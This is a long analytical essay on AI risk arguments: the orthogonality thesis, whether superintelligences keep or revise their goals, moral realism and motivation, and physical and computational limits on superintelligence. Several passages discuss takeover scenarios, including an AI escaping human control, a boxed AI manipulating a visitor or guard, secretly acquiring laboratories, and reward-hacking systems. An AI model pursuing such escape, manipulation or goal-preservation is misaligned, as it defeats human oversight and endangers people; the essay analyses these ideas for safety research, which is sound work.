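If we always say this, no change of goal can count against the claim that final goals are stable. The paperclip maximiser that gives in to its captor doesn't solve this problem, because its old goal recommends the change. Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind. He concedes this when discussing whether objective moral truths could influence a superintelligence, but the problem exists whether or not there are such truths.

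His argument still applies to an agent that judges everything, including its own future goals, by one fixed standard. Such an agent would keep its goal except in special circumstances. But the argument can't show whether the AIs that people build will be agents of this kind. An AI could also make paperclips only until it finds something worthier to do, and Müller and Cannon could say that a general intelligence would be more like that.

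They would then have to explain what "worthier" means to the AI. When a reader pressed this point, Müller replied that he and Cannon had no theory of goals. He thought it was an open question whether some goals must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything at all. Häggström's argument applies to any goals that must stay fixed. If none must, it is hard to know where the AI's reflection would lead, and it might lead somewhere worse. Müller also wondered whether he would have to assume that an AI would reflect on its goals in a way that resembles human moral reflection, and an optimist would certainly have to assume something like that.

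*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges goal integrity in a different way. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that the pessimists' argument is about taking suitable means to one's ends, not choosing good ends. But they claim that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal by the time it stops taking the means to it.

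One critic tested this in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't failing to pursue anything she wants. The critic argued that she was irrational on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and chose not to do something necessary for getting one. Southan answered that an agent in her position could foresee the failure and judge it irrelevant, because it would happen when she no longer had the goal.

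Another commenter expressed the difference between these views in symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_t$ the agent's way of valuing states at that time, with $t_0$ as the present. An agent could try to maximise either of these:

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that maximises the left-hand sum judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. It has no such reason if it maximises the right-hand sum, because it then judges each moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment. But the commenter pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve.

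The critic is right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she will still care. Many human goals are like this. A father who makes a will wants his children to have the money after his death, when he won't want anything. But Southan and colleagues' argument shows that goal integrity requires more than skill at finding means. The agent must also care now about what happens after its goals have changed, and developers may or may not build AIs like that.

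### Do real AI systems have one final goal?

Goal integrity is easiest to apply to an AI with a single final goal. Its implications for the systems that companies train today are much less clear. In the LessWrong discussion, even a defender of the standard view said that very few people expect AI to work like the formal models. He thought a real system's goal would emerge from something complex, as in current deep learning.

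Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), gives a reason to expect intelligence and goals to be less closely connected in AI than in people. He is answering the objection that humans regularly revise their final goals. He replies that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. He also replies that an AI may get its final goals from a process unrelated to its own reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which is a rule for scoring what the system does, and the system learns to get high scores. Developers can train a system to score well on almost any reward function. Some systems trained on video games became very skilled at collecting points without getting any closer to what the designers wanted, for example by moving in circles indefinitely.

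This partly supports the pessimists. The reward function determines which behaviour training strengthens, but a system can learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training, like the AI that collected keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Dung avoids part of this difficulty by using "goal" loosely, to mean a pattern in behaviour. He also leaves open whether developers could produce very broad abilities with an arbitrary reward function, and he mentions the view that systems trained only to match examples can't have goals. Language models get much of their ability from human writing before any reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say what their single final goal would be.

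An AI with many vague or conflicting aims could use some of them to criticise others, as people do. It might give up making paperclips because that interfered with something else it cared about. Müller and Cannon's picture of a mind that reconsiders its goals would fit this AI better than Häggström's. But the result of its reflection would depend on the aims it started with, which might not include human welfare.

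Häggström passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong that we picture an AI's goal as moving through the set of possible goals as the AI reflects, until it reaches one that the AI keeps. According to orthogonality, the AI could settle on almost any goal. If every sufficiently intelligent mind had to arrive at the same morality, there would be only one possible final goal. The number of possible final goals might also be somewhere in between. Developers would then need to find out which of them would be good for us, and start the AI with a goal close enough to one of those.

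### An argument that keeps to one meaning

Müller and Cannon don't claim to have shown that AI is safe. They say they could be wrong somewhere, and that even a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage. When readers asked for a more formal version of the argument, Müller suggested one whose first premise is that there is a risk of extinction if there is a realistic prospect of an AI that is out of human control and can have any goals. He doubted that one AI could meet both conditions, because he thought an AI able to think broadly enough to escape control would also reflect on its goals.

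Pessimists can accept that a superintelligent AI would reflect on its goals. They can use "intelligence" throughout to mean the ability to predict, plan, persuade and invent in every domain that affects whether people keep control of the AI. Their premises are then that people may build an AI intelligent enough to escape control, and that such an AI could have a harmful final goal and keep it after reflecting on it. Neither premise requires the AI to be unable to think about ethics. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the orthogonality thesis, supports part of the second premise by claiming that, for any given goal, an extremely intelligent algorithm with that goal could exist in theory.

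This version is valid, so the argument doesn't have to use two meanings of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon's objection still makes the argument harder to defend, because pessimists can't establish the second premise just by defining intelligence as skill at finding means. They have to defend it for an AI with the full range of abilities needed to escape control, using either goal integrity or evidence about how training shapes goals. Goal integrity makes it plausible that some such AIs would keep a harmful goal, but it doesn't establish how many of the AIs that people actually build would be like that.

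### Moral skill and good conduct

An optimist can make the same kind of mistake with the word "morality". He might argue that a superintelligence would be better at morality than we are, and that beings who are better at morality treat others well. The first claim is plausible if "better at morality" means more skilled at moral reasoning, and the second is nearly true by definition if it means better behaved. But a superintelligence could have the skill without behaving well. Dung accepts that it might be the best at saying what one ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without wanting to do what one ought.

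An optimist could answer that the two go together in practice. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. If that is right, it may be evidence that intelligence helps people see through a vicious ideology. But those people already had ordinary human sympathies, and some belonged to groups that the Nazis persecuted, so we can infer little from them about a mind without such sympathies.

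The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more serious argument, which Dung also discusses. Railton suggests that learning how the world works and learning to respond to what matters ethically depend on each other. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If he is right, developers might not be able to remove an AI's moral responsiveness without damaging its general ability to solve problems. His argument offers a reason why ability and good conduct might develop together, though he doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

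Its weak point is the word "responsive". A good poker player responds to signs of fear in his opponent by raising the bet. Learning to negotiate or persuade may well require an AI to notice what people feel, but an optimist has to show that it also requires the AI to care. According to Dung, an optimist would succeed with evidence that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. Without that evidence, an optimist could still appeal to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it.

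## Would knowing what is right change what a superintelligence wants?

Even if moral internalism is true, it can't make a superintelligence good by itself. An optimist who expects an AI to find out what is right and then do it needs four claims:

1. *Truth*: some moral claims are true, whatever anyone wants.
2. *Discovery*: a superintelligence would find out which ones.
3. *Motivation*: knowing them would give it a motive to act on them.
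4. *Priority*: that motive would prevail over its other goals.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would do what is right. If any one is false, it might not. There might be no moral truths to discover, or it might never discover them. It might also know what is right but have no motive to do it, in which case it could answer every ethics question correctly and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. Or it might have that motive but act on a stronger one, as a person might sincerely believe he should give his savings to charity but spend them on a boat.

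Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". (He counts three parts, because he has in mind a motive strong enough to compel action.) He remarks on how benign the universe would be if it were true, since any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would be bound to strive for the good. He doubts that we live in such a universe, but he accepts that philosophers still dispute every part of the combination.

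A forum essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, makes a more modest version of the argument. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they will tend to have true moral beliefs. Believing that an act is wrong is a very good reason not to do it, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. One reader fairly objected that the essay draws a conclusion about what is "likely" from tendencies that might be weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are moral truths and that discovery, motivation and priority each have an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before. The chance of all three is only 51 per cent.

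Specialists disagree about two of the claims. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of those who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. One reason they might reject it is David Hume's view that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, and moral judgements are beliefs about facts, a moral judgement can't supply a motive by itself.

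Someone who rejects moral realism can't use this argument for optimism, but doesn't have to be indifferent to human extinction. Häggström, who is sceptical of realism, says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects realism but is as certain as realists are that stomping on babies is wrong.

### Reasons to expect insight to change goals

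Kant made the most ambitious case for motivation and priority. He thought reason could move us to act without relying on any desire we already had. In one of his examples, a man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan when he knows he can't. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, so he can't consistently want everyone to act as he plans to. Kant thought a perfectly rational will would always do what was right, and that humans experience morality as a set of commands only because their desires pull the other way.

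An optimist could hope that a superintelligence would be more like Kant's perfectly rational being than we are. But that being is good because no desire conflicts with its reason, whereas an AI that wants to make paperclips has a very strong desire that does. The AI could also make a promise it doesn't intend to keep without contradicting itself, because it can lie without wanting everyone else to lie. There would be a contradiction only if it first accepted that it should act only on principles that everyone could follow, and a pessimist will ask why it would accept that.

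A similar difficulty affects an argument from theology. Danaher mentions the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who has argued that omniscience may imply perfect goodness. On this view, a being that knew everything would know what was best, and would do it if nothing led it astray. But a superintelligence would not know everything, and a goal left over from its training might well lead it astray.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another forum essay, starts from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although he knows how much it will hurt. According to the essay, anyone fully rational would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and a machine vastly cleverer than von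 Neumann would likewise see that pleasure, unlike paperclips, is worth pursuing.

The essay also argues that an AI that could take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, which it couldn't learn just by looking at the world. It would be strange if it could discover truths of that kind but no moral ones. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker doesn't settle the matter, since we can also imagine someone who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which he thinks is false.

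This comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would discover what is right much better than the claim that it would then want to do it. A mathematician who finds out that a number is prime doesn't usually want anything new as a result. Even discovery may be harder in ethics, because mathematicians can check one another's proofs, whereas two moral outlooks can each be consistent and still contradict each other. An AI that reasoned carefully from a bad starting point might arrive at a consistent but bad morality. The essay is cautious about its conclusion, giving the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50 per cent and putting the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8 per cent.

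### What the history of clever people can show

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson argues from history instead. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also claims that few great scientists backed the Nazis. The professors who did, he says, were mostly second-rate and resented their better colleagues, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. He calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of orthogonality. In his view, the Allies won partly because their cause was better and so attracted more of the cleverest people.

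The record is less clear than that, since Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Aaronson says Martin Heidegger is exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi, but this reasoning makes it too easy to discount a counterexample.

A little evidence also comes from ordinary people. A reader of *If Moral Realism is true* consulted PersonalityMap, a website that uses an AI model to predict correlations between survey answers. He asked how scores on an American college entrance test related to several statements about doing good, and found no meaningful positive link. This evidence is also weak, because the site predicts what people say about themselves, and good people may be modest.

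Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks someone would normally have to make an effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that extent, so he replaces the orthogonality thesis with what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

A reader of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* replied that Aaronson was attacking a stronger thesis than the one defenders of orthogonality hold. Aaronson rejects only the claim about what is likely, not the one about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds that a well-known statement of the thesis by Stuart Armstrong can be read either way. But a pessimist needs the claim about likelihood to predict catastrophe by default.

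Aaronson later recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a post of the same name, and said he had failed to see as far ahead as they had. He was about to debate orthogonality with Soares, so he evidently didn't think the matter was settled.

### Great skill without full rationality

Bostrom had already discussed a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but says he could still be intelligent. For example, the man might be very good at planning, and find the cheapest dental work and book all of it for Tuesdays.

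Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent who understood them, they might not move an AI. The AI might be impeccably skilled at choosing means to its ends but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. It might also lack a faculty needed to understand the moral facts completely.

He adds that orthogonality could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. A superintelligence might never acquire those beliefs, and then the claim about discovery would fail. It might acquire them but have a stronger desire that overrides them, and then the claim about priority would fail. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or desire, so we could hardly assume that moral beliefs would motivate it.

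Bostrom's reply rebuts the claim that a clever and immoral AI is impossible, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would lack moral understanding. A pessimist who assumes the AI would be more capable than any human in virtually every domain has to explain why moral understanding would be an exception, or accept that the AI would have it and argue that it wouldn't care.

To deceive and manipulate people, an AI would only need to know what they believe about right and wrong. An optimist might object that it would have to understand morality, since moral beliefs influence so much of what people do. But an atheist can predict which days the churches will be full without deciding whether God exists, and an AI could likewise predict our moral reactions without deciding whether any of them are correct.

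### Dung's reply to internalism

Dung considers two reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would have to be moral. One is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. He replies that an agent can be skilled at moral reasoning without having moral motives.

An internalist would object that anyone who reaches a moral conclusion is motivated to act on it. Dung discusses internalism separately and gives the optimist the most helpful version, strong internalism, which allows no exceptions. Many philosophers accept only a weaker view, that someone who makes a moral judgement has this motive if she is psychologically normal or practically rational, or meets some other condition. Others think she always has the motive but that something else may override it. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, or might have stronger motives, so these weaker views are not enough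 for the optimist's argument.

A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give students wise advice, but feel no inclination to do anything she calls right. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Strong internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that she is making sincere moral judgements. They think she may be using "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or may not fully grasp the concept.

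Dung applies this to a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this outcome. It implies that the machine's declaration wasn't a genuine moral judgement, which Dung observes "is not comforting."

He seems to be right. If we defined a sincere promise as one that the speaker intends to keep, con men would no longer count as making sincere promises, but they would be no more honest. Strong internalism guarantees motivation in the same way. This makes it harder to establish that an AI has discovered what is right, because the AI counts as having judged that killing is wrong only if it is already inclined not to kill.

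An optimist could reply that humans make genuine moral judgements, so a machine that surpassed us in every domain would make them too. But the amoralist lacks the motive, and Dung argues that this lack has nothing to do with her intelligence. Even if the optimist refuses to call a machine without that motive a superintelligence, it could still be better than everyone alive at science, persuasion and war.

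A Kantian can object more strongly, because his claim is about how reason affects an agent, not just about what counts as a moral judgement. But he holds that moral judgements motivate an agent only to the extent that the agent is practically rational. He would have to show that an AI needs this kind of rationality to become powerful, and Bostrom's caveat is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Can intelligence do without human values?

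Dung thinks orthogonality would be undermined if some abilities required particular final goals, but he finds some reason in AI research to doubt that they do. He notes a few limits on what developers can train a system to pursue, such as that it may learn nothing if rewards are too rare, and he concludes only that there is a risk of dangerous goals. To conclude that there is a significant risk of extinction, he says, we would also need the strong assumptions that superintelligence is likely to exist and that giving it harmless goals is very hard.

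Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, tries to establish something like the connection Dung asks for. He begins with living things, which must constantly repair and feed themselves to stay alive. Natural selection has given them many internal mechanisms for choosing well. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison before it does harm. These mechanisms evolved together with perception and learning, so an animal notices mainly what matters to its survival. It has no separate store of neutral knowledge that it could use for any purpose.

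He thinks that any intelligence needs values of some kind to tell it what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences of moves. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no computer could examine them all. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. Heylighen calls the difficulty of finding the relevant ones the frame problem, and argues that a machine with nothing but a single goal to guide it would never get past it.

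Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem by learning what people find plausible. They absorb human values along with human knowledge because the same texts contain both. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will be far more likely to say that it is morally wrong than that it is a type of motor sport. A model asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production will look for better machines and materials but won't propose using human flesh. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He also thinks they have no wish to dominate us, because developers select them for usefulness rather than survival.

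This argument doesn't need moral realism. A model trained in this way would absorb the values of the people whose writing it learned from, whether or not those values were correct, and a model trained on the writings of cruel people would presumably learn cruelty. Heylighen cites studies in which language models that reason better also do better on moral problems. Those results may be an encouraging sign that models can discover what is right, but they aren't evidence about what the models want.

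His argument from the frame problem also doesn't establish his conclusion. A machine must have some way to tell what is relevant to its task, but this doesn't have to include human decency. Chess programs defeat every human without examining $10^{88}$ sequences, because they have learned which positions tend to lead to a win. A paperclip maker would need a similar sense of which plans tend to lead to paperclips. It might learn from human writing that people resist being killed, and treat this as a practical difficulty.

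Heylighen also argues that no agent could remove every obstacle to its goal, since the obstacles would include termites, rust, sunspots and meteorites. That is true, but an agent can be dangerous without removing every obstacle, as human conquerors have been.

Heylighen and Dung disagree less than they appear to. Dung defends a claim about what is possible, and Heylighen accepts that possibility when he discusses AI agents that copy themselves. He says that if people allowed such agents to multiply and vary, those best at spreading would take over. They could compete with us for electricity, and their intelligence would make them far more dangerous than a computer virus. These agents would be intelligent and have values hostile to ours. His case against orthogonality is therefore about how people make language models at present.

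The argument deserves some weight as a claim about likelihood. A system that learns nearly everything it knows from people's writing is less likely to have a wholly alien goal than a mind picked at random. But developers also train these systems by reward, the part of AI research that Dung relies on, and reward can strengthen behaviour that none of the writers would have approved of. Only evidence about how trained models behave can show which influence is stronger.

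### Would moral truth favour human survival?

Even if a superintelligence did whatever was right, people would be safe only if the right thing was to let them live. Müller and Cannon admit that objective morality might prescribe the extinction of humanity. They say that calling this an existential "risk" would then hardly be in the spirit of the phrase. They add that people who warn about AI do not think extinction could be ethically best and still sad for us as humans.

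Häggström replies that Bostrom comes very close to it in his 2014 book. In Bostrom's example, the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggests that if we could choose the AI's values ourselves, we could compromise by keeping the Milky Way and giving the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, to hedonium.

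Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it, and *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* agrees. That conclusion is acceptable to someone who cares only about what is right, but not to an optimist who promised that the AI's intelligence would keep people safe.

We can add this possibility to the calculation of risk. Let $t$ be the probability that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it. Let $r$ be the probability that it would kill us if it did not act on moral truth, and $q$ the probability that doing right would mean ending humanity. Then

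$$P(\text{extinction}) = (1 - t)\,r + t\,q$$

Häggström considers the first part of this sum and argues that uncertainty about moral realism should lower our estimate of the danger, but not to zero. (He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at somewhere around 10 per cent.) With invented values of $t = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, the first part is 10 per cent, half of what it would be if moral insight were impossible. If $q$ is 0.1, the second part adds 5 per cent. If $q$ were greater than $r$, we would be safer with an AI that never discovered morality.

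Nearly every human moral outlook condemns killing everyone. If our moral beliefs are a fair guide to the truth, this is a reason to think $q$ is small. But a reader of *If Moral Realism is true* pointed out that if our moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us. An optimist who expects a superintelligence to correct our moral mistakes therefore has to assume that we aren't mistaken about the value of our own survival.

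## What limits hold for any intelligence, in harm and in benefit?

Pessimists and optimists agree that there are limits to what a superintelligence could do. Pessimists say the AI they fear would have to obey the laws of physics. The optimist Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most diseases, but he warns in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". This agreement settles very little, because a limit matters here only if it is low enough to prevent what pessimists fear or what optimists hope for.

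### How far ahead anyone can see

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that greater intelligence does not always let an agent see further ahead. It would if the world were as predictable as the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, when he described an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so saw the future as clearly as the past. But in a chaotic system, any small error in what we know about the present grows exponentially, so no agent can predict the system beyond some point, however intelligent it is. Weather is the usual example. After about ten days, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

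The limit is easiest to calculate for a simple game. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has radius $R$, and the gaps between them are $L$ wide. Suppose we are wrong about the ball's path by a small sideways distance $d_0$. Because the disk is curved, the real ball and the ball we predicted hit it at slightly different angles, and they leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least $2L/R$ times as far apart as before. After $N$ bounces, the error is

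$$d_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0$$

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An error the size of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces ($5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ metres). That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball we expected to hit the middle of a disk might miss it.

Better instruments help surprisingly little. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach. Leaving out a constant, it is

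$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\delta}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the initial error, $\delta$ is the largest error we can tolerate, and $\lambda$ measures how fast errors grow. For the pinball, $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$ per bounce. If we can tolerate an error of 2 cm, a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre lets us predict about three bounces. Locating it to the width of an atom is a million times more precise, and lets us predict about 12. Heninger thinks nobody could do better than that, but the exact figure hardly matters, because another millionfold improvement would add fewer than nine bounces.

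### Steering by what is predictable

Chaos rules out stories in which a superintelligence succeeds by planning a long, precise chain of events. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group that also published the pinball essay, describes an AI locked in a box by its makers. The AI says something to a visitor that leads him to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with microscopic factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because something chaotic would disturb the chain long before the end. That seems right, but few people's fears depend on a plan like this, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

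A capable agent would usually choose a plan that didn't need such foresight. Heninger observes that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually looks like this, because it is foolish to get into a situation that demands genius. Similarly, a roof keeps people dry even though they can't predict next month's weather.

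An agent can also correct its mistakes as it goes. Suppose a player could locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course just as precisely after every second bounce. The error would never exceed about 2.5 mm, so he could keep the ball in play indefinitely. An AI that can keep watching and adjusting therefore needs only short forecasts. But it has to keep acting, which gives people more chances to notice and stop it than if it only had to say one perfect sentence.

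AI Impacts suggests that chaos may make people harder to manipulate. Nerve cells sometimes behave chaotically, and when they do, exact forecasts of their behavior typically fail within a second. An AI might therefore be unable to copy a guard's brain, try a thousand speeches on the copy and use the one that works. But manipulation can work without such a copy. A con man who sends the same dishonest letter to a million people needs to know only that about one in a thousand will pay. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that even a superintelligence couldn't become much better at persuasion than the best human manipulators, but had not yet checked how good those are. This guess is much weaker than the result about pinball.

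### Problems that more thought can't solve

Some problems would take too long to solve even though we know their rules perfectly. A modern encryption key may be one of about $10^{77}$ possibilities. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need more than $10^{51}$ years to try them all, and the universe is about $10^{10}$ years old. This limit is less certain than the one on pinball, because nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. An AI could also get round it by stealing the key from someone who has it. For many hard problems, an imperfect answer is good enough. A delivery company that can't find the shortest route through a thousand towns can use one that is slightly longer.

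Logic sets limits too. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of rules for reasoning is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could follow it, there are some statements the rules can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing showed soon afterwards that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Ganguly combines these results with chaos to argue that no computable agent could determine, for every possible environment, how far ahead it can predict, but he only sketches a proof. Even if the proof is sound, an AI could still learn its limits in the environments that matter to it, as weather forecasters have done.

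In other cases, the limit is a lack of information. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and if each experiment depends on the result of the last one, even a million brilliant researchers can't run them all at once.

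Limits of this kind may weaken with time. Amodei expects that AI would at first have to wait for the same experiments as everyone else, but would gradually find ways around them. For example, it might learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals. But it could never get around the laws of physics, such as the rule that nothing travels faster than light.

### Would an AI's intelligence keep growing?

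Pessimists often expect an AI to keep improving its own design until it is far beyond us. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that intelligence would grow fast enough for long enough. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough. For example, world population was growing very fast in 1960, and a well-known model from that year implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

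He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as it had in 1971. An AI that tried to improve itself would also run out of easy improvements after a while.

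A single slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster, even if the other steps take no time. For an AI trying to improve its hardware, the slow steps include digging mines, building factories and supplying electricity. Chips are also approaching physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

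Thorstad's remaining reason is that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil prospecting, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance grew only linearly.

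The straight line depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. If we care about who would win a contest between AI and humans, the odds may be the better measure.

If research becomes 18 times less productive, 18 times as many researchers can keep up the old pace, and AI might supply millions of them. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the problem, no matter who is working on it. That is true, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers, so the growing difficulty alone doesn't show that progress will slow.

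Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. His argument is strong against anyone who simply assumes that an AI would go from human level to almost unlimited ability within days, but much weaker against Karnofsky, whose scenario involves a large number of human-level AIs and doesn't depend on an explosion.

### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky's scenarios of catastrophe often include machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in the 1980s. In 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could never work as people imagined. He said any "fingers" that picked up atoms would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for the space and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and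 that molecular machines in living cells already build proteins. Smalley answered that the machines in cells need water and can't make most of the materials engineers want.

Cells show that some self-copying molecular machinery is possible, but not that anyone could build a general-purpose version. A superintelligence would be better than we are at finding out whether one can be built, but if it's impossible, no amount of intelligence could build one. Pessimists could then fall back on Bostrom's point that some other technology would work just as well.

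If these machines are possible, chaos wouldn't stop an AI from designing them, because engineers keep conditions in factories predictable. The need for experiments is a more serious obstacle. Amodei thinks that anyone who designs hardware has to test it, learn what went wrong and try again, because some facts can't be deduced. Good simulations could replace some of those tests. He notes that AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than decades of physical modelling had. But AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories, and nobody has a similar collection for machines that don't exist yet.

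A pessimist who says that an AI would have such machines within days is therefore assuming that it would need hardly any tests. A period of several years is easier to accept, but the AI would then need laboratories, materials and helpers for all that time without anyone understanding what they were for. This might happen, as governments have kept large weapons projects secret for years, but those governments controlled the land, the police and the newspapers.

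### Curing every disease

Experiments take as long for a helpful AI as for a harmful one. Amodei expects the benefits only if people deal with the risks, so he isn't an optimist in the sense used here. But he gives an unusually careful account of what the AI in the story about medicine could do. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much its intelligence would help when other things limit research.

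He estimates that biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that most advances in biology follow from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that cleverer people would have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers also tend to make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

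Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to check the claim. In this economic model, research consists of many tasks, and doing one of them brilliantly can't make up for doing another slowly. Suppose a third of the research budget now goes on equipment and other things besides staff, and machines become infinitely good at every task they do. If people still do a share $h$ of the tasks that human researchers do now, then with bottlenecks of typical strength the greatest possible increase in the rate of progress is

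$$\left(\frac{3}{2h}\right)^2$$

| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

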